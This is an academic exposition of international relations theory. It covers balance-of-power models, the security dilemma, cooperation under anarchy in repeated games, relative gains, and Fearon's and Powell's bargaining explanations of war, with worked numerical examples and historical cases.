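States that want to survive under anarchy have to rely on themselves. When one becomes much stronger, the others can build up their own forces or ally with one another. Waltz contrasted this with a contest for party leadership, in which the losing candidates usually rally behind the winner because he poses no danger to them. States have more to fear from a winner, so Waltz expected them to join the weaker side if they were free to choose. A balance results even if every state would prefer to dominate the others.

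Waltz did not require states to be especially rational. He argued that if some did well, the rest would copy them or suffer for it, much as inefficient firms copy their rivals or go bankrupt. In *International Relations Theory*, a textbook on game theory, Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false", but says it may be close enough to the truth in some settings.

The balance of power has no equivalent to the price of tin. A state that fears a stronger neighbour has to estimate that neighbour's forces and intentions, and no single number combines what all the other states know about them. A state also gains less than a firm does from responding correctly. A firm that cuts its use of expensive tin saves money whether or not other firms do the same, but states facing a would-be conqueror, like the three allies with their army corps, would each prefer others to supply the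 forces.

Waltz's predictions were also less definite than the economists'. Vernon Smith could predict six trades at $2.00, while Waltz predicted only that a new balance would eventually form after somebody upset the old one, without saying when or which states would form it. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he still expected other countries to balance against the United States but accepted that his theory could not predict when, so a critic might have to wait a long time for evidence against it.

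The historian Paul Schroeder argued in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) that European states facing a threat had often tried to stay out of the way, joined the stronger side or looked for an arrangement that would remove the source of the conflict. Many had cooperated with Napoleon before they fought him. The political scientist John Vasquez complained in 1997 that realists had protected their theory by adding explanations for whatever states did. Waltz replied that he had set out to explain why balances of power recur, not the foreign policy of each state.

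Waltz concluded that war would be frequent and that states would rarely cooperate except against common enemies. According to Kydd, defensive realists kept Waltz's assumptions but rejected these conclusions, because states that seek only security under anarchy do not necessarily fight or even come into conflict.

### Niou and Ordeshook's three states

The political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook wrote down the assumptions exactly, as a cooperative game, in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), which made it possible to check whether the conclusion followed. In their game, states want as many resources as possible, which they also use to fight. Any state or alliance with more than half of the total can defeat the rest and take their resources.

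Suppose A has 120, B has 100 and C has 80. The total is 300, so anyone with more than 150 can conquer the others. A and B threaten to destroy C and divide its 80 so that each has 150. Neither would agree to the other having more, since the other could then conquer it.

C can save itself by giving 30 to A, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. A then has as much as B would ever allow it to gain from the attack, so it has no reason to join one as long as it prefers a gift to a war. B and C together also have 150, so they can hold off A but cannot defeat it. C could have made the gift to B instead, but it would have had to give 50 to bring B up to 150. If A and C had threatened B, B could also have saved itself by giving 30 to A.

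Being the largest state is therefore useful when the others are under threat, but it does not protect that state from being threatened. If B and C threaten A, A has to give up 50 to B or 70 to C. The model does not determine which pair will make the first threat.

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability in *The Balance of Power* (1989). A system is stable when no state risks losing its sovereignty. Resource stability also requires that the distribution of wealth and power change only when some economies do better than others. With resources of 120, 100 and 80, all three states can survive, but a threatened state has to give up some of its resources. Once one state has exactly half of the total, no state can extract any more from another.

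A balance of power can protect the states that maintain it without protecting others. A small state may be unable to save itself even when no other state has half of the total resources. Suppose four states have 100, 100, 90 and 10. Any two of the larger states have more than half the total, so they never need the smallest to form a winning alliance. The smallest also has too little to raise any of them to 150, which is half. The others can divide it without any of them becoming dominant, so its independence depends on their restraint. In the model, a state is sure to survive only if some alliance would need its resources to win. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole of Poland and remained roughly balanced against one another.

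The model supports Waltz's conclusion but not his account of how states behave. He expected threatened states to side with the weak against the strong. In the model, C instead strengthens the strongest state, A, until A is exactly as strong as the other two combined. The result is also fragile. If A's economy grows by 1% while the others stand still, A has more than half of the total power and can conquer both. No government can measure power that precisely. Ordeshook and colleagues' book later covers growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

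The total in this model is fixed, as it was when three states had a territory to divide, but here a state that has lost everything cannot return with a better offer, because it has nothing left to offer and no army to fight with. Every state fears being eliminated this way, so it is afraid to help a partner gain more than half of the total. That fear makes the system stable, which the division of territory alone did not.

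In the 1986 model, coalition members can act together without worrying that a partner will cheat. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, removed this assumption. In the new model, states move one after another and no outsider can enforce their agreements. They claimed only that "there exists at least one world", an abstract one, in which a balance of power secures the sovereignty of every state. They compared this world to the frictionless planes in introductory physics. The result shows that the idea is coherent, but it gives little guidance about how often the real world resembles the model.

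### The balance of power in history

Scholars have to agree on what balance-of-power theory says before they can test it. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a seven-player simulation study, quotes Ordeshook and colleagues' complaint that "balance of power" may refer to a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of international systems, the goals of leaders or advice about how to achieve peace. Europe was unstable by the formal models' standard of system stability, even in periods that historians consider well balanced, because states such as Poland were eliminated. Waltz's standard was looser, since he expected only that no state would remain dominant for long.

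Most evidence for that expectation came from modern Europe, where Habsburg Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to conquer the continent. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) reported eight case studies from outside modern Europe. They covered more than 2,000 years and included the ancient Near East, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, and China before its unification. These systems met Waltz's two conditions, but one power still came to dominate several of them. Wohlforth and colleagues found the record inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance.

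In China, the state of Qin faced six main rivals in the third century BC. They formed alliances against it several times, but each rival was better off letting another do the fighting. Qin bribed officials, made separate deals and attacked the rivals one by one until it conquered the last of them in 221 BC. It had also reformed its army and administration, so it could govern the land it took and use it to support further conquests. Wohlforth and colleagues thought that this ability to absorb conquered territory did much to explain whether a system stayed balanced, and that balance-of-power theorists had mostly ignored it.

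In *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed how Wohlforth and colleagues had stated the theory and interpreted the history, and they defended both in the same journal. Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, defended the theory differently, arguing that it had never applied everywhere. They found that over five centuries, European great powers often formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate the continent by land, but seldom against the leading sea power. The stronger the sea power became, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. States more often allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argued that this was because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their neighbours' territory.

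Their defence preserves Waltz's prediction for Europe but undermines his explanation. If armies provoke balancing and navies do not, a balance depends not only on anarchy and the wish to survive but also on what the strongest state could take from the others and whether it would want to. The conquests of Rome and Qin remain a problem even for the narrower version, because both were land powers that threatened their neighbours' existence. The theory would rule out very little if defenders replied that every empire eventually falls and a new balance forms, since the Roman Empire dominated the Mediterranean for some four centuries.

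### Possible reasons for the difference

Two of the models above show that whether an interaction is positive-sum or zero-sum does not by itself determine whether order emerges. Niou and Ordeshook's states divide a fixed total and still reach a stable result. Scarf's three traders would all gain from exchange, but their prices may never settle. The other explanations for why order emerges from trade and not from power politics are how many actors there are, what they know, what happens to those who fail, what scholars can observe and who enforces the rules.

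Markets usually have more participants than international systems. Kydd writes that many international events involve two countries and that few leaders matter in most of them. But Smith's market worked with 22 people, and he thought small numbers were no obstacle as long as bids were public. Adding participants narrows the range of stable prices in a market, but makes it harder to find a stable division of a territory that any majority can seize. The number of participants therefore matters less than what a small group can do for its members and to outsiders.

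The lack of a price is a more serious difference. States in a crisis have reasons to misrepresent their strength and resolve, as Kydd points out, while a trader who pays $2.00 has at least shown that the good is worth that much to him. Yet Gode and Sunder's programs barely responded to one another and still realised nearly all the possible gains. Every trade their market's rules allowed left neither trader worse off, so even random choices tended to increase the total gains. This part of the explanation does concern sum type. When one state buys weapons, it may become safer and its neighbour less safe, so a series of individually sensible purchases can leave both with higher taxes and no more security.

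Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition eliminates firms that make bad decisions, whether or not anyone understands why the survivors succeed. Waltz relied on a similar process but admitted that it was weaker among states because few of them die. He thought Uganda was more likely to last another century than Ford or IBM. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that about half the states on a map of 1816 had since disappeared, but hardly any had done so since 1945. Governments cannot learn much from so few eliminations. Faster elimination would not necessarily help, because Qin eliminated its rivals and left no balance of power. In a market, by contrast, other firms can hire a failed firm's workers and new firms can enter. This difference depends on whether the winner can prevent new competitors from appearing,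 not on whether the parties' gains add up to zero.

Scholars of markets also have far better data, for reasons unrelated to sum type. An experimenter chooses the buyers' and sellers' limits, so she knows the predicted price before anyone trades, and she can repeat the experiment with another class. Historians have perhaps a dozen well-documented systems of states, and have to infer each ruler's aims and estimates from surviving records. But the comparison is a little unfair to international relations, because economists' best evidence comes from markets for a single good, whereas balance-of-power theory is supposed to describe a whole system. Theories of whole economies have the problems that Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu identified, and economists cannot repeat the history of an economy either.

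Enforced property probably matters most. All the market experiments had enforced rules, and none allowed theft or extortion. Smith's traders had to honour their bids. Gode and Sunder's software rejected any trade at a loss, and without that rule the average gain was about a fifth lower. Property law does something similar in ordinary markets, since people who can refuse a deal and keep what they own will accept only deals they expect to benefit from. Sum type therefore depends partly on enforcement. A merchant and a customer want the same things on a lawless coast as in a city with courts, but on the coast each has to pay for guards. The economist Jack Hirshleifer later asked what kind of order could survive among people who have to defend their own property.

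## Cooperation between states without an enforcer, 1978 to 1991

States have to defend their own property, and many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming honest neighbours, but a country that lives on imports may need a navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy can cut off other countries' trade. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) worked out when the problem is severe and when it is mild.

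Before the First World War, Britain regarded Germany's new fleet as a purely offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but thought the British overlooked that their own navy could hold Germany's colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

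### Fear without greed

States can end up arming against each other even if none of them wants anything the others have. Jervis explained this with the Stag Hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. With two hunters and payoffs from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), the game looks like this:

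| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A leaves** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither hunter gains by betraying a loyal partner, but A should stay only if B is at least 50% likely to stay too. If the payoff for being left alone were −9 instead of 1, A would have to be about 92% sure that B would stay. For states, staying means disarming and leaving means arming, and the payoff of −9 might represent conquest. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

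After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what a troublesome state intended, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it would already be in serious danger by the time an aggressor had revealed itself. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and Britain rejected that claim.

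### Attack and defence

The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which is partly a matter of cost. Suppose a state needs to spend only $50 to offset every $100 its neighbour adds to its forces. If one side adds $100, the other adds $50, the first responds with $25, and the race dies out after they have spent about $200 between them. If it takes $150 to offset $100, each response is larger than the last.

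The other part is whether an army does better by striking first. If it does, a frightened state may attack a neighbour that wanted peace. European leaders before 1914 remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected the next war to be similar, so they recruited allies in advance and raced to mobilise once war seemed likely. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

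A state can escape the dilemma if it can buy protection that is useless for attack, such as fortresses. Russia's railways had a wider gauge than its neighbours', which would hinder an invader's supplies. When such choices exist, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by buying weapons suited to attack. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga objected that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis accepted that many weapons are ambiguous. Egypt, for example, needed anti-aircraft defences to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. But Jervis still thought some differences were clear enough to matter, and he combined the two conditions in a table of four worlds.

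| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close, because of what its leaders believed. | There is a dilemma, but states can often be secure together. Most of history is like this. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces differ** | There is no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Europe could have been like this in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

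Nuclear weapons reverse some of the labels "offensive" and "defensive". No country can shield its cities from a large nuclear attack, but a country that can retaliate after one has little reason to strike first. The effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage. A system that protected cities would be offensive, because its owner could attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are defensive, because they are poor at destroying the other side's submarines. Each side can therefore ignore how many of these missiles the other has, provided neither believes in limited nuclear war.

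An advantage for defence may be less reassuring than Jervis suggested. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence is strong, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, even a greedy one waiting for its chance, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its motives. In Montgomery's view, a state can show its intentions without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage.

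### The weight of the future

In the Stag Hunt, trust is enough for states to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by cheating even when it is certain that the other will cooperate, so it needs a reason beyond trust, which repeated play can provide.

Let *T* be the payoff for cheating a partner who cooperates, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low for players who are impatient or who think the relationship may soon end. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them cheats, and then defect forever. Cooperating is worth

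*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*),

and cheating now is worth

*T* + *wP* + *w*²*P* + … = *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both by 1 − *w* shows that cooperating is at least as good when *R* ≥ (1 − *w*)*T* + *wP*, which is the same as

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

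Governments are unlikely to punish a single offence forever. Tit for tat, the strategy that Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It is more forgiving than permanent punishment, so it requires players to be more patient. Against tit for tat, a player could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and this is unprofitable only if *w* is at least two-thirds. Even patient players will both defect if each expects the other to defect whatever happens.

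Cooperation also unravels if both players know which round is the last. Neither would cooperate in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the beginning. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) replied that governments seldom know when their dealings will end. His essay introduced a collection of studies that applied the theory to arms and money. He named three conditions that affect cooperation: the payoffs, how much the players value the future, and the number of players.

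Governments can change all three. A country that stations troops on an ally's frontier would lose them if it abandoned the ally, so its promise to help is easier to believe. A deal to exchange a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars is safer as a long series of small deliveries and payments than as one transaction. A state that worries about a single large betrayal can threaten to retaliate on another issue that comes up regularly.

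Cooperation usually becomes harder as the number of players grows, partly because it is harder to retaliate against only the one that cheated. If one of twenty prisoners confesses, the other nineteen can punish that prisoner only by harming themselves too. In 1914, retaliating against one member of an alliance meant retaliating against all of them. International institutions can help by defining what counts as cheating and by punishing only the cheater. During the Cold War, the Western allies and Japan kept an agreed list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet Union, so nobody had to retaliate over exports that were not on it.

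In the collection's closing essay, Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that institutions could reinforce reciprocity without replacing it. Keohane, a leading theorist of international institutions, accepted the realists' assumption that states are self-interested and have no government above them, but argued that this did not justify their pessimism about cooperation. The mathematics supports his view that cooperation is possible under anarchy, but it does not establish how often states meet the conditions for it.

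Oye cautioned that an interaction resembles a repeated game only if each round leaves later rounds much as they were. Annual changes to military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack when offence is dominant does not, because it could change what the victim is able to do afterwards.

### Why one betrayal matters more in security

In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Lipson (1984) thought it misleading to blame the security dilemma on anarchy alone, since states have no common government in economic affairs either, yet cooperate extensively there. He explained the difference by what happens to a state when its partner cheats. In security, the cheated state may suffer grave losses at once, and it is harder to see what the other side is doing. In most economic matters, it loses some sales or revenue, finds out why and can respond.

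A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, and suppose that cheating a cooperating partner eliminates it with probability *q*. The cheat then collects 5 in every later round, because nobody is left to retaliate. If the victim survives, both defect forever. Cheating is now worth

5 + (1 + 4*q*)*w*/(1 − *w*),

and cooperation is worthwhile only if *w* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *q*)).

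| Chance that cheating eliminates the victim | Least weight on the future that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 or more | None below 1 |

In the usual model, a patient state has less reason to cheat because it cares more about the long punishment that would follow. But when cheating is likely enough to eliminate the rival, a patient state has as much reason to cheat as an impatient one, because it also values the long future without that rival.

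The threshold measures only the temptation to cheat, while Lipson's argument was largely about what cheating does to the victim. Suppose *w* is 0.9 and a state is deciding whether to cooperate in the first round with a partner that may always defect. If cheating cannot eliminate anyone, cooperating is worth the risk when the partner has at least a 6% chance of being trustworthy, because the state risks losing 1 in the first round for a large gain later. If cheating eliminates the victim a quarter of the time, leaving it with nothing from then on, that chance must be at least about 32%. Two governments that would both keep an agreement may therefore sign a trade deal but refuse to disarm.

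Poor monitoring has a similar effect. A cheat who goes unnoticed for *k* rounds collects 5 in each of them, so *w* must satisfy *w*^*k* ≥ 0.5. The threshold is 0.71 if discovery takes two rounds and 0.93 if it takes ten. Lipson noted that opponents of SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons, had stressed how hard it would be to verify. In the same decade, a major achievement of the Tokyo round of trade talks was making hidden import barriers more visible to foreign producers.

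Lipson acknowledged exceptions, mostly in monetary affairs. On 15 August 1971, the United States stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. A government that had kept its dollars, trusting the promise to exchange them, could not reverse that choice the next day. Oye similarly argued that when countries hold one another's currencies as reserves, a devaluation can impose a loss all at once, much as a surprise attack does. Some economic agreements thus have the problem that Lipson associated with security.

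### Relative gains

Cooperation theorists had assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that they had misunderstood realism. A state with nobody to protect it must also worry that a partner will gain more from a deal and later use the advantage against it. Enforcement would not remove this concern, since the partner could keep the agreement and still become dangerous.

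Grieco expressed the idea as a formula. If a state gains *V*, its partner gains *W* and *k* measures how much the state cares about the gap, then its payoff is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Suppose a trade agreement gives one state 4 and the other 10, compared with 0 each without it. If the first state values the agreement at its own gain minus *k* times the gap between the two gains, its payoff is 4 − 6*k*. It refuses if *k* exceeds two-thirds, even though the agreement would make it richer.

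If both states have the same *k*, the formula leaves the common half of their payoffs unchanged and multiplies the competitive half by 1 + 2*k*. As *k* grows, almost any deal becomes a nearly pure contest. A larger *k* also makes cheating more tempting when both states gain equally from cooperation. With *k* = 1, the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 5 to 10, and the threshold for *w* rises from 0.5 to 7/9.

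States that care about relative gains can still agree if the one that gains more compensates the other. If the state that gained 10 handed over 3, both would gain 7 and neither would have a reason to refuse, however large *k* was. Grieco's argument is therefore strongest when states cannot compensate each other or cannot tell in advance who will gain more.

In 1991, Robert Powell argued that models need not assume states dislike a partner gaining more than they do. A state that cared only about its own wealth could still worry about a partner's larger gain if the partner could use it to attack. Suppose an agreement gave one state 10 and another 4, and the first could then build an army and take 5 from the second. The second state would end up 1 worse off than with no agreement, so it would refuse. If conquest would cost the first state 8, more than the 5 it would take, it would not attack,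 and the second could safely accept.

On this view, *k* depends on how useful force is. In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) wrote that one could treat Grieco's formula as a "reduced form", a shorthand for the results of a fuller model, but doubted that Grieco saw it that way. Powell's version is more useful because it distinguishes between states that might fight each other, which should worry about gaps in gains even when negotiating only over tariffs, and states that have ruled out war, which should not. Allies may even welcome each other's strength. Jervis observed that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed.

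Also in 1991, the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that the concern weakens as the number of states increases. A simple version of his argument compares a state's gain with the average gain of all the others. In the agreement that gives one state 4 and its partner 10, adding an outsider that gains nothing reduces the others' average from 10 to 5. The first state then refuses only if *k* exceeds 4. With two outsiders, the average is 3⅓, which is less than the state's own gain, so it accepts for any value of *k*. A state that stayed out would fall behind if its rivals traded with one another.

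The average is a good measure only if all the other states are equally dangerous. A country with one powerful neighbour gains little security from being ahead of states on another continent, and for much of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each had only one serious rival. A research project described in CORDIS, the European Union's database of EU-funded research, also disputed Snidal's conclusion for public goods shared by many states. Outsiders can enjoy such goods without contributing to them, so the states that contribute may fall behind.

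### Harder bargaining

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a longer future can delay cooperation as well as help sustain it. The formula for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma includes only the helpful effect. Governments can write a trade or arms agreement in many ways, and they must choose one before they can enforce it. The more they value the future, the more they gain from holding out for a better version.

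In Fearon's model, two states choose between two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each prefers a different one, and they hold out until one of them concedes. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the agreement they have chosen. If the agreements give the first state *x* and *y* a year, with *x* the larger, and the second state gets the rest of a total of 1, the average delay is

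(*x* − *y*)/(*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*))),

where *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their yearly losses without an agreement.

Suppose the possible divisions are 60:40 and 40:60, each state loses 0.1 a year without an agreement, and a cheat would get 1.2 a year until discovered. Fearon's formulas give these results:

| Yearly discount rate | How long cheating could go undetected without making it worthwhile | Average delay before agreement |
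|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 years | 2 years |
| 5% | 9.7 years | 4 years |
| 2% | 24 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 49 years | 20 years |

Getting the better agreement forever is worth an extra 2 at a discount rate of 10% and an extra 20 at 1%. A patient state also loses less by waiting until tomorrow to concede. So although patience makes an agreement easy to enforce, it also makes the agreement slow to reach.

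The model also has equilibria in which one state gives in immediately, so the delays are not inevitable even in theory. Real negotiators could also usually propose a compromise between the two agreements. Fearon thought they often hold out anyway, perhaps because each new offer requires a fresh consensus among ministries and interest groups at home. He suggested that the model explained the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier cooperation theory did.

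It applies equally to trade. In 1993 a dispute over French culture held up a world trade agreement that both France and the United States expected to benefit from. Fearon objected to assigning one type of game to trade and another to arms, because governments almost always have to bargain first and enforce afterwards. Lipson's distinction can still fit this framework as a difference of degree, since cheating on arms agreements tends to bring larger gains and take longer to detect.

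### Treaties that held and trade agreements that failed

In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's navy would be too small to defeat the American fleet except near Japan, and the American navy would have no strong base from which to attack Japan. Jervis thought this was one of the most ambitious attempts to help both sides defend themselves at once. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had withdrawn. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against ballistic missiles in a 1972 treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

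The great powers of Europe also managed their disputes through the Concert of Europe, which Oye's collection dates from 1815 to 1854. In that collection, Jervis argued that such cooperation seemed to require a preceding war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest. Such a war was not enough, however, since attempts at similar cooperation collapsed after both world wars.

Economic cooperation could fail even when governments dealt with each other for generations. In the same collection, John Conybeare examined the long trade conflict between England and the Hanseatic League, a group of mostly German trading towns, and asked why endless repetition had not produced robust cooperation. He also examined the American Hawley-Smoot tariff of 1930, which affected many countries at once, so no two governments could settle the matter alone. Competitive devaluations followed in the same decade.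 Trade did not guarantee peace either, since the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they went to war.

The size and visibility of a single betrayal explain these cases better than a simple division between trade and security does. A new battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so a state that keeps to a naval treaty has time to respond to one that does not, whereas a devaluation can happen overnight. But neither explanation fits the Hanseatic conflict well, since both sides had plenty of chances to retaliate. It is also easy to decide after an agreement has failed that cheating must have been tempting.

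Arms control is still rarer than cooperation in trade. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is the difficulty of monitoring a state closely enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base. They present evidence that this problem undermined arms control among the great powers between the world wars and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Monitoring tariffs poses no comparable problem, because a country can publish them without making itself easier to attack.

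The treaties that governments signed are also a biased sample. As Fearon pointed out, states have little reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they do not expect to be able to enforce. A good record of compliance with arms treaties may therefore mean only that governments never attempted the difficult ones.

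## War as a costly failure to agree, 1988 to 2018

A war that ends with a new border leaves both sides worse off than if they had drawn the same border without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Historians often explain a war by showing that the leaders who began it expected to gain more than they would lose. Fearon replied that such leaders would have been even better off with a settlement that gave them the same things without fighting. He similarly objected that anarchy, the absence of an authority above states to prevent them from using force, doesn't by itself explain why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute.

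### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B disagree about how to divide a territory, and let *x* be the share that goes to A. In a war, A would win the whole territory with probability *p*, and otherwise B would win it. Fighting would cost A the equivalent of a share *a* of the territory and would cost B a share *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from a war and won't accept less in peace. B expects 1 − *p* − *b*, so it won't let A have more than *p* + *b*. Both prefer peace if

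*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

If *p* is 0.6, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.15, A expects 0.50 from a war and B expects 0.25. Any division that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both than war. The width of this range, 0.25, equals the amount the war would waste. A's chance of winning shifts the range without changing its width. If that chance rose to 0.8, A would accept no less than 0.70, and B would concede up to 0.95 rather than fight.

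Fearon's own example has the same numbers as the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, in which each state expected 30 from fighting.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the states don't know it. It also assumes that the leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like. Fearon doubted that many leaders had liked gambles in which they could lose their state, though he thought Hitler might have been an exception.

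### Optimism and bluffing

If both sides are optimistic about winning, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.75, while B puts A's chances at 0.45. With the same costs as before, A demands at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.60. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin with a disagreement like this.

Fearon thought this explanation incomplete. Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, each must know something that the other doesn't. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know. But each also wants favourable terms, so a weak state has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a state with a good plan of attack has a reason to hide it.

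War can also begin when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose A can occupy part of the territory, after which B decides whether to fight. Both know that *p*, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.10. B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. If A takes 0.65 of the territory, B gives way in either case. If A takes 0.85, B gives way only if its cost is 0.25; otherwise it fights, and A can expect 0.50 from the war. Taking 0.85 is worth 0.675 to A on average, which is more than the safe 0.65, so A does it and runs a 50% risk of war. (If war cost A 0.20, taking 0.85 would be worth only 0.625, and A would take the safe amount.) B can't prevent this by saying that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

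To convince A, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would hurt its leaders politically if they broke it. Such actions can themselves make war more likely.

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because doing so would have revealed how far Germany was backing Austria.

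Ten years earlier, Russia had refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders were almost certain they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argued that Japan could not use this knowledge to get a settlement, because the Russians would not have believed mere assertions and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made victory less likely.

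### Promises that a stronger state would break

States with no secrets from each other can still fail to agree if one is about to become stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large and fast the change has to be for this to happen.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.7 from next year on. Both states value each year's yield at 0.9 of the previous year's. If B fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of getting 0.8 a year, which is worth 5.6 in total. If B waits, A could expect 0.56 a year from fighting, so B will have to concede that much and keep only 0.44. Even if A lets B have the whole yield this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4.4, or 4.96, to B. B therefore attacks, although peace would give the two states 10 to share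 and war gives them 8.

A would like to promise that it will take less when it is strong, but it would have no reason to keep the promise. For very patient states, B attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. In this example, a rise of more than 0.25 is enough.

A slower rise need not lead to war. If A's chance of winning went from 0.3 to 0.7 in ten equal yearly steps, peace would be worth about 7.5 to B. B could keep the whole territory for two years and then concede a growing share, and A would not attack in the meantime because it would do better by waiting.

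Fearon pointed out that B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. He quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had begun as a preventive war. He also noted that a rising state might avoid such an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, which may be why eighteenth-century states that gained territory often agreed to compensate their rivals.

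In these models A becomes stronger without choosing to, whereas real states often choose to. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued that the most dangerous shifts in power usually come from deliberate military investments, such as nuclear programmes. A state would not make such an investment if it knew that its rival would see it and attack, so on their account preventive war also requires uncertainty about what the rival is building.

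An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.5 if B did. With the original costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, A will refrain from attacking only if it receives at least 0.60, and B will refrain only if A receives at most 0.65. If the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.45, A would need at least 0.65 and B would allow it at most 0.60, so under any division at least one of them would want to attack. Powell explains this in the same way as preventive war. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

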